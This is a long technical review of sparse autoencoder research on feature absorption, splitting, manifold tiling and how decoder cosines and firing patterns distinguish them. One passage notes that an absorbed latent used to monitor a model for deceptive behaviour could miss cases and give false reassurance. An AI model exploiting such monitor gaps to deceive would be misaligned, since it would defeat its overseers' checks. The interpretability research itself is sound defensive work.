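The same dictionary did violate the condition on text unlike its training data. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, so it fires very widely on French Wikipedia. There, a latent for "as" and "like" fired only when the foreign-word latent was active, which made it look like that latent's child. On English text, it almost always fired without the foreign-word latent. The violation therefore came from the new data, and the network needn't represent "as" as a kind of foreign word.

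These results fit the theory, but we can infer little from them about how much absorption the dictionary contains. A pair can pass on a single token where the child latent fires alone. Chanin and colleagues' toy model with occasional exceptions would also pass, even though its parent latent fired at only two-thirds of its proper strength. The frequency cutoff also excludes most latents for individual words like "short", the kind that did the absorbing in Gemma.

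Training may not reach an optimum at all. With only one parent and one child feature, the best dictionary has a latent for the parent and a latent for the sum of the two. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, where up to half the features were children of the other half. None of the autoencoders learned a latent that cleanly combined two features, and none recovered all the features. A further 3,300 runs with a faster training method gave the same result.

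Plascencia's autoencoders instead reconstructed the data almost perfectly with latents that mostly matched no single feature, and they activated far more latents than there were features present. The task was hard, with an average of up to eight features active at once in only 64 dimensions, so this result doesn't make absorption in language models less likely, and Chanin and colleagues measured that absorption directly. But it does mean an argument about the best dictionary can't replace such measurements.

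### How absorption differs from refinement and tiling

In absorption, the larger dictionary still has the broad latent, whereas in refinement and tiling no single latent replaces it. The broad latent has much the same decoder direction as before and still fires on many of its cases, so someone who looks at its strongest examples would give it the same label.

A person can state the split between lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" in a few words and use it to predict which latent will fire. When latents tile a continuous feature, the boundaries between them may be arbitrary, but nearby values go to the same latent or to neighbouring ones, so a range such as "about 10 to 15 degrees" still describes a latent fairly well.

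No such description works for latent 6510. It doesn't fire on "short", which is as typical an S word as those it does fire on. To predict the exceptions, you would need to know which other words have their own latents. The exceptions also depend on the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues found that the letters most affected by absorption varied widely between dictionaries trained on the same network.

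This affects how easily a researcher can recover the whole concept by combining latents. Combining the two "L" latents recovers most words that start with L, but recovering every S word might require a long list of word latents, each adding very little. In the k-sparse probing results, each latent beyond those of a clean split raised F1 by less than 0.01.

The training objective doesn't distinguish a useful split from a harmful gap, which is why Dorrell can treat them as one phenomenon. The difference matters a lot to someone using a latent as a detector. Chanin and colleagues give the example of monitoring a model for deceptive behaviour. A latent that misses cases for no visible reason could give false reassurance, even if every case it flags is correct.

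### A second meaning of "absorption"

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" to mean nearly the reverse, where a parent and its children collapse into one shared direction. For example, a single "fruit" latent replaces the latents for apple, banana and pear. It fires on every case, but the dictionary no longer distinguishes between the three fruits.

They derive when this is worthwhile under a penalty on L0. Let child $i$ have the direction $u+\alpha r_i$, where $u$ is the shared direction, $r_i$ is specific to the child, and $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ. All the $r_i$ have length one and are perpendicular to $u$ and to each other. If $k$ children are active, $k$ child latents reconstruct the activation exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. One parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2k$. The parent latent is cheaper when

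$$\lambda>\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four. With only one active child it is infinite, because using the child latent activates no more latents than using the parent latent and makes no error. The formula therefore doesn't cover "short", where only one child is present. Chanin and colleagues measured latents skipping cases, and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues list this as a separate phenomenon that their theorem does not predict.

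In simulations that compared the two losses directly, the switch to the parent latent happened within 15 percent of the predicted threshold in all 30 settings. This mainly confirms the algebra and the shortcut of using the most common number of active children. Trained TopK autoencoders came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

The evidence from a language model is less direct. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues used families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word relations, to study dictionaries for Pythia-160m, a small open model from EleutherAI. They predicted that families with a higher threshold would show less absorption. They had required a correlation of -0.6 or lower, but their first planned test gave +0.41. They traced this result to a bias from family size, then developed and finalized a different measure of how much the parent direction dominates the dictionary before testing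 new families. In the new families, the correlations were -0.605 at layer 6 and -0.914 at layer 11, after adjusting for family size.

The new families make it unlikely that the second measure worked only on the data used to choose it. But at a given family size, the estimated threshold depends only on how much the children differ, so the correlation may mean only that the shared direction dominates less when the children differ more. That could be true without any threshold.

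## Does splitting ever stop as the dictionary grows?

Widening the dictionary further might help tell real sub-concepts from a continuous feature. If the network has a fixed number of sub-concepts for base64, the splitting that took its latents from one to three to many more should end once each sub-concept has a latent. If a feature is continuous, any piece of it can be divided again, so splitting should go on for as long as the dictionary grows. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compare endless splitting to measuring a coastline, where a finer ruler gives a longer result. The test needs no labels or interventions, but splitting can continue after every sub-concept has a latent, and it can stop even when the feature is continuous.

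### Loss curves on artificial manifolds

To study the continuous case, Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders of many widths on points from a single artificial manifold and plotted the total loss against the number of latents. Training encourages further splitting only while this curve is falling, because extra latents don't reduce the loss once the curve is flat.

Their manifolds were hollow spheres of radius one in different numbers of dimensions, the simplest being the circle. On the circle, the loss levelled off after a few dozen latents, which fits the tiny gains in the circle calculation. A sphere in more dimensions has far more directions to cover, and for some of these spheres the loss was still falling slowly at 10,000 latents. In six to eight dimensions, the loss was roughly proportional to $n^{-0.05}$ between 100 and 10,000 latents, where $n$ is the number of latents. Using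 a hundred times as many latents therefore lowered the loss by only about a fifth.

When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped falling at about $2q$ latents, where $q$ is the number of dimensions. This is four latents for a circle and 16 for a sphere in eight dimensions. Michaud and colleagues think the autoencoders had stopped dividing up the surface and were using two latents for each coordinate axis, one per direction, because a latent's activation can't be negative. JumpReLU autoencoders levelled off at the same point.

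The varying distance is arguably the more realistic case. In Olah's picture of a feature manifold, distance from a fixed point gives the feature's intensity, and few features would always occur at the same intensity. Michaud and colleagues worried that large dictionaries might waste their latents on a few common manifolds, and they call the plateau probably the strongest argument against this worry. In their model, each feature has a frequency and a loss curve, and the best dictionary distributes its latents to minimise the frequency-weighted sum of the losses. If the curve for a common manifold falls slowly compared with how fast feature frequencies drop, most of the latents in a large dictionary go to that manifold. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

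They could not say whether this happens in real models, because nobody knows how fast feature frequencies drop in a language model or what shapes its manifolds have. They looked for signs of crowding in Gemma Scope, since latents that tile a manifold finely should have neighbours pointing in almost the same direction. Few latents had such neighbours. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the dictionary they inspected, all those neighbours were dead. This makes very fine tiling of low-dimensional manifolds unlikely there. It doesn't exclude coarse tiling, because even eight latents spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with their neighbours.

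### One latent per ray

Dorrell works out where splitting ends for an ideal dictionary with an L1 penalty and as many latents as it can use. Whenever latents with different directions fire together, replacing them with a single composite latent lowers the L1 penalty. Therefore, in the best possible dictionary, only one latent fires on each activation, and it points from the bias straight towards that activation.

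Activations that lie on the same ray from the bias can share a latent, even if their distances from the bias differ. The smallest optimal dictionary therefore has one latent for each ray that contains data, and splitting ends when every such ray has its own latent.

Because of the penalty, rays whose data all lie less than $\lambda/2$ from the bias are an exception and need no latent. Under the loss defined earlier, an activation at distance $r$ from the bias should fire its latent at strength $r-\lambda/2$, or not at all if $r$ is below $\lambda/2$. Dorrell also derives a stopping rule. Adding a latent to an optimised dictionary can lower the loss only if some activation has a reconstruction error longer than $\lambda/2$.

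This rule shows why an ideal dictionary never finishes a circle. With $n$ evenly spaced latents, the error is longest halfway between two of them, where its length is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2\cos(\pi/n)}$$

This is above $\lambda/2$ for every $n$, so one more latent always helps. But with 24 latents the excess is already below 1 percent, which could easily be too small to affect a real training run.

Dorrell checked the ray argument by training a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross. The bias settled in the middle, and only four latents were active, one for each arm. The position of the bias matters because the rays start from it. When the penalty is weak, the best position is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations.

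### Counting the rays

The table compares how different kinds of feature should split. We assume that the bias lies where none of the features is present, which is reasonable if each feature is usually absent.

| What the network represents | Rays | Splitting in an ideal dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ categories that exclude each other | $m$ | Ends at $m$ latents |
| $k$ features that can occur together, each at a fixed strength | Up to $2^k-1$ | Ends, but possibly at an enormous width |
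| Two features that can occur together at varying strengths | A continuum | Never ends |

Exclusive categories behave as the proposed test predicts. If a network has a separate direction for each of ten languages and each text is in only one, there are ten rays. There are still ten if the strength of each feature varies, because a stronger "French" lies further out on the same ray.

When features occur together, each combination generally points in its own direction, so three features that are either on or off can produce seven rays, one for each non-empty combination. Twenty-five such features can produce up to 33,554,431 rays, about the number of latents in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. An ideal dictionary would keep splitting long after it had a latent for each of the 25 features, so someone watching it grow might conclude that there were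 endlessly many sub-concepts.

Splitting has no end when feature strengths vary. If two features have perpendicular directions and strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$, their sum lies at an angle of $\arctan(s_2/s_1)$ from the first direction. Strengths between 0.5 and 2 give every angle from 14 to 76 degrees, and no finite number of latents can cover all of those directions. Yet each feature still has a single direction and a strength, as the linear representation hypothesis describes. The extra latents would represent ever finer proportions of the two features, as Till suggested for composite latents.

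Endless splitting therefore doesn't prove that the network has a feature manifold, because two ordinary features are enough to produce it. A typical token in a language model presumably has many features present at varying strengths, so almost every activation would lie on its own ray. In the limit, the ideal dictionary would have one latent per activation, and would list the data instead of describing the network.

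Splitting can stop even when the underlying quantity is continuous. Dorrell shows that if all the activations lie on one straight line, the best dictionary needs at most two latents, one for each side of the bias. With a weak penalty, it needs only one if more than half of the activations share the lowest value. For example, a network could represent temperature continuously along such a line, and splitting would stop at two latents, "colder than usual" and "warmer than usual". Someone applying the test would mistake these for two sub-concepts.

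### Why the loss curves flattened

The ray argument also makes the plateau that Michaud and colleagues found harder to understand. Moving a point directly away from the bias keeps it on the same ray, so points at distances between 0.5 and 2 have the same rays as a hollow sphere. An ideal dictionary should keep splitting in both cases, and doing so would also make L1 much lower. In eight dimensions, describing a point with coordinate axes gives an average L1 of 2.33 times its distance from the centre, while using one latent per ray gives at most that distance.

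There are two likely reasons why the trained autoencoders did not achieve this gain: their encoders may be unable to produce the better activations, or training may have failed to find them. One reason to suspect the encoder is that its threshold can't suit every distance. For example, if 24 latents on a circle are each tuned to fire on an arc of 30 degrees at distance 1, each fires on an arc of 122 degrees at distance 2, so about eight latents fire at each point instead of two. At distance 0.5, none of them fires.

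Removing the threshold makes a latent fire in the same directions at every distance, but then it fires on half the sphere. In that case, extra latents can't lower L1 at all if the reconstruction is exact. To see why, measure $x$ from the bias. The autoencoder has to reconstruct both $x$ and its opposite $-x$, and subtracting one reconstruction from the other gives

$$\sum_i (w_i\cdot x)\,d_i = 2x$$

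Applying this along each of the $q$ coordinate axes and adding up the results gives

$$\sum_i w_i\cdot d_i = 2q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_i \|w_i\| \ge 2q$$

because every $d_i$ has length one. A latent's average activation over a sphere is proportional to the length of its encoder weights. The average L1 therefore has a minimum that doesn't depend on the number of latents, and $2q$ latents placed along the axes already reach it. For the unit circle this minimum is 1.273, the same value as for four latents in the circle calculation.

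Dorrell reaches the same number by a different argument. The ideal activations usually require latents to inhibit one another, which a plain ReLU encoder can't do. A plain encoder can still match the ideal if no two decoder directions have positive cosine similarity, but a $q$-dimensional space has room for at most $2q$ such directions.

The encoder therefore looks like the better explanation, but this is an inference, since neither Michaud and colleagues nor Dorrell tested it. A trained encoder can keep its thresholds and leave some reconstruction error, a case the minimum derived above doesn't cover.

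Training could also be at fault, since the autoencoders Plascencia trained never reached the best dictionary either. Dorrell's guarantee that training can't get stuck in an inferior solution requires at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ activations, or about 500 billion latents for a million activations. But Michaud and colleagues used the same training schedule for both kinds of data, and on the hollow spheres it found dictionaries that used many latents. If training is to blame, it must have become much harder once the distances varied.

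Two experiments could settle this. The first would replace the encoder with an algorithm that searches for the best activations for each point. If the loss then kept falling beyond $2q$ latents, the encoder had caused the plateau. The second would start a ReLU autoencoder from a fine tiling and continue training. If it kept that tiling, with a loss below the plateau, the encoder could represent the better solution and ordinary training had missed it.

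If the encoder is the obstacle, splitting on a continuous feature in a real dictionary could stop because of the autoencoder's design, and a better encoder would make it start again. The character-count manifold in Claude 3.5 Haiku may not be an example of this. Its ten latents are close to the 12 that the plateau would predict for six dimensions, but they cover successive ranges of the count and don't sit at opposite ends of axes, so the similar numbers may be a coincidence.

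### How the penalty changes the answer

Bereska and colleagues ran the test on a network that should have only a limited number of meaningful features. The network had 64 hidden neurons and learned three tasks, each of which was to tell whether four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. They trained dictionaries with 32 to 1,024 latents at several strengths of the L1 penalty.

With a penalty weight of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01, it kept rising over the whole range of widths. A weight of 10 suppressed the features altogether. Bereska and colleagues conclude that an adequate penalty reveals the network's own structure, while a weak one lets the autoencoder cut single features into arbitrary pieces.

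Their number of features is not a count of latents, however. They take each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation over the data and compute

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four latents with equal shares give $F=4$. If one latent has 70 percent of the activation and three others have 10 percent each, $F$ is 2.6. Rare latents hardly affect this measure. If latents that make up 5 percent of the activation all split into equal halves, $F$ rises by just 3.5 percent, so the curve could look flat while many narrow latents were still splitting.

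The measure also doesn't capture whether latents fire on the same inputs. $F$ rises when several latents replace one and divide its inputs between them, but it rises just as much when they all fire together on every input. The growth under the weak penalty might therefore be redundancy instead of splitting. This would be plausible because redundant latents add little to the loss when the penalty is weak. Tiling a circle also has less benefit then, because it lowers the loss by reducing L1, which is weighted by $\lambda$.

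The curves seem more likely to have levelled off because of the penalty, the training and the way $F$ weights the latents than because the rays ran out. If the three tasks use separate bits, the 12 bits have 4,096 possible settings, which could produce up to four times as many rays as the largest dictionary had latents. If the plateau depends on the penalty, the method is hard to transfer to a language model. On the parity tasks, the researchers knew roughly what to expect and could recognise an adequate penalty. In a network whose features are unknown, they would have to pick the penalty at which the curve levels off, so the levelling off would no longer be evidence that the number of features is finite.

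*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* contains the clearest case in which a larger dictionary outperforms a smaller one even though there are no finer features to find. In its example, 1,000 random latents do better than the best possible pair on two round clouds of points. Shi and colleagues point out that the construction doesn't depend on the sample, so the larger dictionary can't have done better by memorising particular points.

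Small deviations add up over many dimensions. If a cloud has a spread of 0.2 in each of its 100 dimensions, a typical point lies about 2 units from its centre, and almost every point has its own direction from the bias. Two latents can indicate which cloud a point belongs to, but a thousand can also describe part of its random scatter, which lowers the loss. An ideal dictionary would therefore keep splitting latents as it grows, even though the data was generated from only two features.

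Widening the dictionary reduces reconstruction error much more on real activations than on random data, though. Shi and colleagues report a comparison by Gao and colleagues in which the error fell roughly as width to the power -0.04 on random Gaussian data of matching dimension, and -0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. Leaving aside any constant part of the error, making the dictionary ten times wider would reduce the rest by about 9 percent on the random data and 45 percent on GPT-2. The added latents must be picking up some structure in GPT-2 that random data lacks. That structure could be new concepts, finer sub-concepts, common combinations or pieces of a low-dimensional manifold, since all of them would lower the error.

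## What firing patterns and decoder directions can tell apart

A falling reconstruction error shows that the added latents describe something, but not what they describe. More evidence comes from the angles between the trained dictionary's decoder directions and from which latents fire on the same inputs. Each explanation of splitting makes predictions about both.

### What each account predicts

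In the earlier example of violins, drums and pianos, each latent is an equal mix of a shared parent direction and a perpendicular component of its own, so every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5. A set of $k$ such siblings spans $k$ dimensions and has no natural order, since each latent is equally close to all the others.

Suppose $n$ latents tile a circle centred on the bias point. Two latents that are $j$ steps apart have a cosine of $\cos(2\pi j/n)$. With eight latents, the cosine is 0.71 for neighbours, 0 at two steps, -0.71 at three and -1 on the opposite side. With 24 latents, neighbours reach 0.97. If we list the latents in order around the circle, the high values in the similarity matrix form a band along the diagonal. However many latents there are, they span two dimensions. With an ideal encoder, each point on the circle activates one latent or two neighbours, so latents further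 apart never fire together.

Under absorption, the parent latent does not fire when the child latent does, and the child's decoder direction includes the parent's. If the child's direction is an equal mix of the parent's direction and one specific to the child, it has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent. Two such children have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, so each child is closer to the parent than to the other children.

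The table adds the grid of three colours and three shapes for composite latents.

| Account | Decoder cosines | Dimensions spanned | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement: $k$ siblings | 0.5 for every pair | $k$ | One at a time, if the sub-concepts exclude each other |
| Tiling: $n$ latents on a circle | $\cos(2\pi/n)$ for neighbours, falling to about -1 on the opposite side | 2 | One latent or two neighbours at a time |
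| Composites: 3 colours × 3 shapes | 0.5 if they share a colour or shape, otherwise 0 | 5, for nine latents | One at a time, if each input has one coloured shape |
| Absorption: a parent and $m$ children | 0.71 between parent and child, 0.5 between children | $m+1$ | Parent silent when a child fires |

The exact cosines assume equal mixes, and real latents can be far from equal. In the Gemma dictionary where a latent for "short" absorbed the first letter, that latent's cosine with the "starts with S" probe was only 0.12, so the rest of its direction was about eight times as long as the letter component. A search for pairs with a cosine near 0.71 would have missed this case.

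### The pattern of cosines matters more than their size

The points on a circle may also share a direction. For example, a network could represent hues on a circle and add a general "colour" direction to all of them. If each latent is an equal mix of the shared direction and its position on the circle, the cosine at $j$ steps becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\pi j/n)$$

With eight latents, the cosines are 0.85, 0.5, 0.15 and 0, and they average 0.43 over all pairs. This is close to the 0.5 for siblings, so we can't distinguish the two accounts by average cosine, but we can still distinguish them by the band.

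With only three latents, even the pattern of cosines can't distinguish tiles from siblings. Three evenly spaced latents on this circle have a cosine of 0.25 for every pair, and so do three siblings if the parent makes up a quarter of each direction's squared length. The two sets of directions differ only by a rotation, so no calculation on the decoder directions alone could distinguish them. A fourth latent makes it possible, because four tiles on such a circle span three dimensions, while four siblings span four.

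In a real dictionary, noise gives every latent a small component of its own, so the directions never span exactly two or three dimensions. It is better to measure how much of the variation among the directions lies in the leading dimensions. We should subtract the average direction first, because otherwise a shared parent dominates the result. After that subtraction, the best two dimensions hold 29 percent of the remaining variation for eight siblings and all of it for eight tiles on a circle, whether or not the tiles share a direction.

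### Nearest neighbours in trained dictionaries

In the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Michaud and colleagues checked for crowding, near-duplicate latents were rare, but most latents had closer neighbours than random directions would. In a dictionary of 262,000 random directions in the same space, the cosine similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour would typically be about 0.1.

In the dictionary the researchers inspected, the neighbours above 0.97 were all dead, but many of their surviving partners responded to single digits or single letters. The researchers wonder whether training had started to tile a manifold with these latents, then killed one of each pair to lower L0.

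Latents that researchers count as dead may still fire. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, found that some of its dead latents fired, but very rarely. This probably doesn't support the tiling explanation in Gemma Scope, because a useful tile right next to a latent that covers a common digit should also fire fairly often.

A cosine similarity threshold of 0.97 also detects only very fine tiling. A circle needs 26 evenly spaced latents before neighbours exceed the threshold, and an ordinary sphere needs roughly 240.

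The results were different for InceptionV1, the image-recognition network with the curve detectors. Michaud and colleagues trained a dictionary of 7,680 latents on one of its layers, and a meaningful fraction had a very close neighbour. This might be tiling, but they point out that the latents could also be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage. For example, two copies of a latent that fires at strength 3 can fire at 1 and 2 instead without changing L1. Comparing when the latents fire could settle the question, because duplicates fire on the same images while tiles fire on adjacent ranges.

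A badly chosen sparsity level (L0) can also cause high cosines. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the average absolute cosine between latents was lowest when L0 matched the true number of active features. It rose when L0 was too low or too high, because the latents then mixed several features. A dictionary with high cosines throughout may therefore need a different L0, whatever shape its features have.

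In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) compared latents' decoder directions with their firing patterns. They trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, the smallest model they studied, from three random starting points. Near-duplicates were rare here too. For latents that recurred in all three runs, the median correlation between a latent's activations and those of its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was at most 0.03.

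On a circle, neighbouring tiles both fire on the values between them. If the feature is absent from most tokens, an ideal encoder gives neighbouring tiles an activation correlation of about 0.27 with eight latents and 0.25 with many. The median correlation between nearest neighbours in Lim and colleagues' dictionaries is near zero, so the typical nearest neighbour doesn't behave like the next tile on a circle. Latents for sub-concepts that exclude each other would produce a correlation near zero. But a minority of the latents could still be tiles despite the low median, and neighbouring tiles wouldn't fire together if a TopK autoencoder could use only one active latent per manifold.

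Lim and colleagues also found that latents in crowded parts of the dictionary were more likely to recur across runs than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, thinking that a crowded region would leave more freedom in where the latents end up. Matching latents from different runs had a median activation correlation of 0.90.

High agreement across runs doesn't show that the network has a separate sub-concept for each latent, because tilings of a continuous feature can also agree closely. Nothing about a circle determines where the tiles should start, so suppose two runs produce the same fine tiling, rotated by a random amount. Each latent's closest counterpart is then at most half a gap away, and their correlation lies between 0.72 and 1, with an average of 0.90.

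### How the Ising model measures firing together

Counting how often two latents fire together can be misleading. A latent that fires on almost everything will coincide with every other latent, and two latents may coincide only because both tend to fire with a third. Bhalla and colleagues try to remove these effects with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet influence each other. The procedure has five steps:

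1. Reduce each latent's activation to a binary state, with $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ fires on an input and $s_i = -1$ if it doesn't.
2. Assume that the probability of any pattern of states has the form below, where each latent has a field $h_i$ and each pair has a coupling $J_{ij}$.
3. Choose the fields and couplings that best predict each latent's state from the states of all the others, with a penalty that discourages unnecessarily strong couplings.
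4. Group latents that have strong couplings with each other, ignoring the sign.
5. Check whether the activations in each group vary mainly along a few dimensions.

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big)$$

The field accounts for how often a latent fires overall. The coupling measures whether two latents fire together more or less than expected, given the states of all the others. If only two latents exist, we can calculate it directly from four counts:

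$$J = \frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{n_{\text{both}}\; n_{\text{neither}}}{n_{\text{first only}}\; n_{\text{second only}}}$$

Suppose each latent fires on 200 of 1,000 inputs. Chance alone would make them coincide on 40.

| Inputs on which both fire | Coupling |
|---|---|
| 150 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0 |
| 4 | -0.69 |

If the two latents never coincide, the formula gives minus infinity, and the penalty in step 3 keeps the fitted value finite.

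Two latents can be correlated without being coupled if a third latent accounts for the correlation. Suppose a latent for French text fires on half of all inputs, and two other latents each fire on 80 percent of the French inputs and 20 percent of the rest, independently within each group. These two fire together on 34 percent of all inputs, compared with 25 percent by chance, so their correlation is positive. But their coupling is zero, because they are independent given whether the French latent fires.

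Bhalla and colleagues use the signs to classify how a group represents a manifold. Under capture, the same few latents fire everywhere on the manifold, so their couplings are mostly positive. Shattering produces mostly negative couplings, and dilution produces a mix of both. They average the signs over all pairs to get a score between -1 and 1. A large group counts as shattered if its score is near -1 and as diluted if its score is near zero.

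This classification depends on the number of tiles. With eight ideal tiles on a circle, neighbouring latents fire together on an eighth of the circle, twice as much as expected by chance. If we apply the two-latent formula to each pair separately, the eight neighbouring pairs have positive couplings and the other 20 have negative ones, for a score of -0.43. With 24 tiles, the score is -0.83. With a cutoff of -0.5, the coarser tiling would be classified as diluted and the finer one as shattered, although both are perfect tilings. The full model also conditions on the other latents, so its scores could differ, but the definition doesn't specify a cutoff.

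### Five ways to group latents

Bhalla and colleagues then tested whether couplings group latents better than four simpler measures do: the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used for clustering; the correlation between activation strengths; the probability that one latent fires given that another does; and pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents fire together with how often they would by chance.

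One test compared latents in Llama-3.1-8B, using three each from the colour, day-of-the-week and temperature manifolds. A good similarity measure should give high scores to latents from the same manifold and low scores to latents from different ones. Ising couplings and conditional firing probability separated the three groups most clearly. Decoder cosine similarity and activation correlation did not separate them.

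The test is very small, with nine latents making only 36 pairs, nine of them within a group. The way the researchers chose the latents may also have disadvantaged decoder cosine. They describe using their supervised selection procedure, which removes each chosen direction's contribution before picking the next. This favours latents whose directions differ from those already chosen, so low cosines within a group are partly a result of the selection.

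The comparison gives little reason to fit an Ising model, since conditional firing probability did about as well and needs only counts. It also doesn't test whether a group consists of tiles or sub-concepts. Colours, days and temperatures are different topics, so a measure could separate them just by detecting which latents fire in similar texts.

The evidence from a whole dictionary is more encouraging. Bhalla and colleagues applied their procedure to a BatchTopK dictionary with 32,768 latents, without specifying which manifolds to look for. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one they hadn't known about, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. These examples show that firing patterns can lead researchers to continuous features. They don't show how often the procedure returns a group that doesn't represent a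 continuous feature, and Bhalla and colleagues consider recovery from trained dictionaries unreliable.

The dimension check in step 5 may miss a low-dimensional feature because they apply it to the latents' activations. Eight ideal tiles on a circle fire one or two at a time, so their activations vary in many dimensions even though the circle has only two. The top two dimensions explain about 43 percent of the variance, so there is no sharp drop after the second. Adding up the latents' decoder contributions recovers the two-dimensional circle exactly. For colours and days, Bhalla and colleagues got the most faithful picture by projecting the model's activations onto the space that the decoder directions span. Dimension checks would probably work better in that space too.

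### Order among neighbours

A negative coupling can't show that latents tile a manifold. Zhang and colleagues define splitting so that the pieces hardly overlap, whatever caused the split. For example, if each text is in one language, latents for ten languages exclude each other and so have negative couplings. An absorbed parent and its child also exclude each other.

Mutual exclusion between two latents is hard to detect if both fire rarely. Suppose each fires on one token in 1,000. If they were independent, they would fire together once in a million tokens on average, and a sample of that size would contain no such token 37 percent of the time. Even if they never fired together, their correlation would be only about -0.001. Exclusion is much easier to detect in a targeted sample. In 150 sentences about temperature, two independent latents that each fire on a third of the sentences would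 both fire on about 17, so finding none would be clear evidence of exclusion.

Tiles and unordered categories differ in which latents fire together. As a continuous quantity increases, one latent's activation falls while the next one's rises, so if we link latents that sometimes fire together, tiles on a line form a chain and tiles on a circle form a ring. Latents for unordered categories such as languages may also fire together, because some texts mix languages, but there is no reason for their links to form a chain.

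This suggests arranging the latents by their overlaps in one sample, then checking on new texts whether each latent still overlaps mainly with its neighbours and whether the order follows some measurable quantity. The character-count latents that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku would pass this test, since they respond in order as the line gets longer.

An order among the latents alone doesn't prove that the feature is continuous, because a network could have a separate feature for each school year, with neighbouring years similar enough that their latents sometimes fire together. Inputs with in-between values are therefore the most informative. Their activations should fill the space between two decoder directions if the feature is continuous, and mostly gather near one direction or the other if it consists of separate categories.

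This check has to use the network's own activations. O'Neill and colleagues plotted families of related latents and found that documents activating only one member of a family lay along separate lines. But the plotted points were autoencoder reconstructions with every latent outside the family removed. When only one latent remains active, the reconstruction must lie on that latent's line, even if the original activation lay between two lines. The same lines would therefore appear if the latents tiled a continuous feature.

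Some ordered quantities may also fail the test. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* studied bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. Ordered tiling appeared when the model could compute the quantity from the current token. When the task required combining information across positions or extracting meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. So latents that don't form a clear chain aren't necessarily separate sub-concepts.

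### Curves that bend through many dimensions

The prediction that latents tiling a manifold span few dimensions assumes that the manifold itself occupies few. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku occupies about six, so ten latents tiling it would span about six dimensions, while ten sibling latents would span ten. Noise could easily hide this difference, which is much smaller than the difference between two and ten dimensions.

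Gurnee and colleagues explain that the network bends the curve because it must distinguish nearby counts, such as 41 and 42, to predict a line break. Placing 150 counts along one straight direction would crowd them or require activations of very different lengths, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. Bending the curve through six dimensions is a compromise that keeps nearby counts further apart than a simple arc would.

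Chris Olah expected something like this in his 2024 notes for Anthropic, where he pointed out that neighbouring points on a manifold are nearly parallel, though a network may need to distinguish them. He also warned that dimensions beyond the first few that look like noise may be essential to the manifold's shape. Discarding them to make the manifold look two-dimensional could therefore remove structure the network uses.

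Bending also changes the cosines between decoder directions. In Haiku, the cosine is high between neighbouring character-count latents, negative between latents further apart, and positive again between those further still. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing. They explain it with points on a circle that are each similar only to their close neighbours. Reproducing those similarities exactly takes many dimensions. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the lowest-frequency waves around the circle, and dropping the rest leaves ripples in the similarities.

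A small calculation illustrates this with eight latents at equal steps around a loop. Each point's position in space combines waves that complete one, two or three cycles around the loop, all with equal weight. The last row shows eight siblings for comparison.

| Waves in the loop | Dimensions spanned | Cosine at 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0 | -0.71 | -1 |
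| 1 and 2 | 4 | 0.35 | -0.50 | -0.35 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 0 | -0.33 | 0 | -0.33 |
| Eight siblings | 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three loops represent one continuous quantity, and the latents have the same order on each. But in the third loop, neighbours have perpendicular directions, as do latents three steps apart, so clustering by decoder cosine would not recover the order. Adding a fourth wave and a shared direction would make the eight latents span all eight dimensions, as many as the siblings span.

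The firing pattern can still be informative despite this bending. In the third loop, a point halfway between two neighbouring latents has a cosine of 0.67 with each, and together they can account for 90 percent of its squared length. A sparse autoencoder is therefore likely to activate both, and this overlap would show that they are neighbours even though their decoder directions don't.

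## Days of the week: seven concepts or one circle?

Refinement and tiling could both explain why a latent for days of the week splits. Under refinement, a larger dictionary might learn one latent for each of the seven named days. But language models also represent the days in calendar order around a circle, so the same seven latents could be tiling that circle.

In an online discussion, a researcher studying splitting reported that a single latent for days of the week in a dictionary of 768 latents had split into latents for individual days in a dictionary of 49,152. A plot showed seven latents that each fired on a single day and three that fired on several. The original latent's direction was close to the average of the single-day directions, which is expected whether the days are seven concepts or one circle. Averaging the directions of seven related concepts leaves roughly the direction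 they share, and averaging latents spread around a circle does the same because their positions on the circle cancel.

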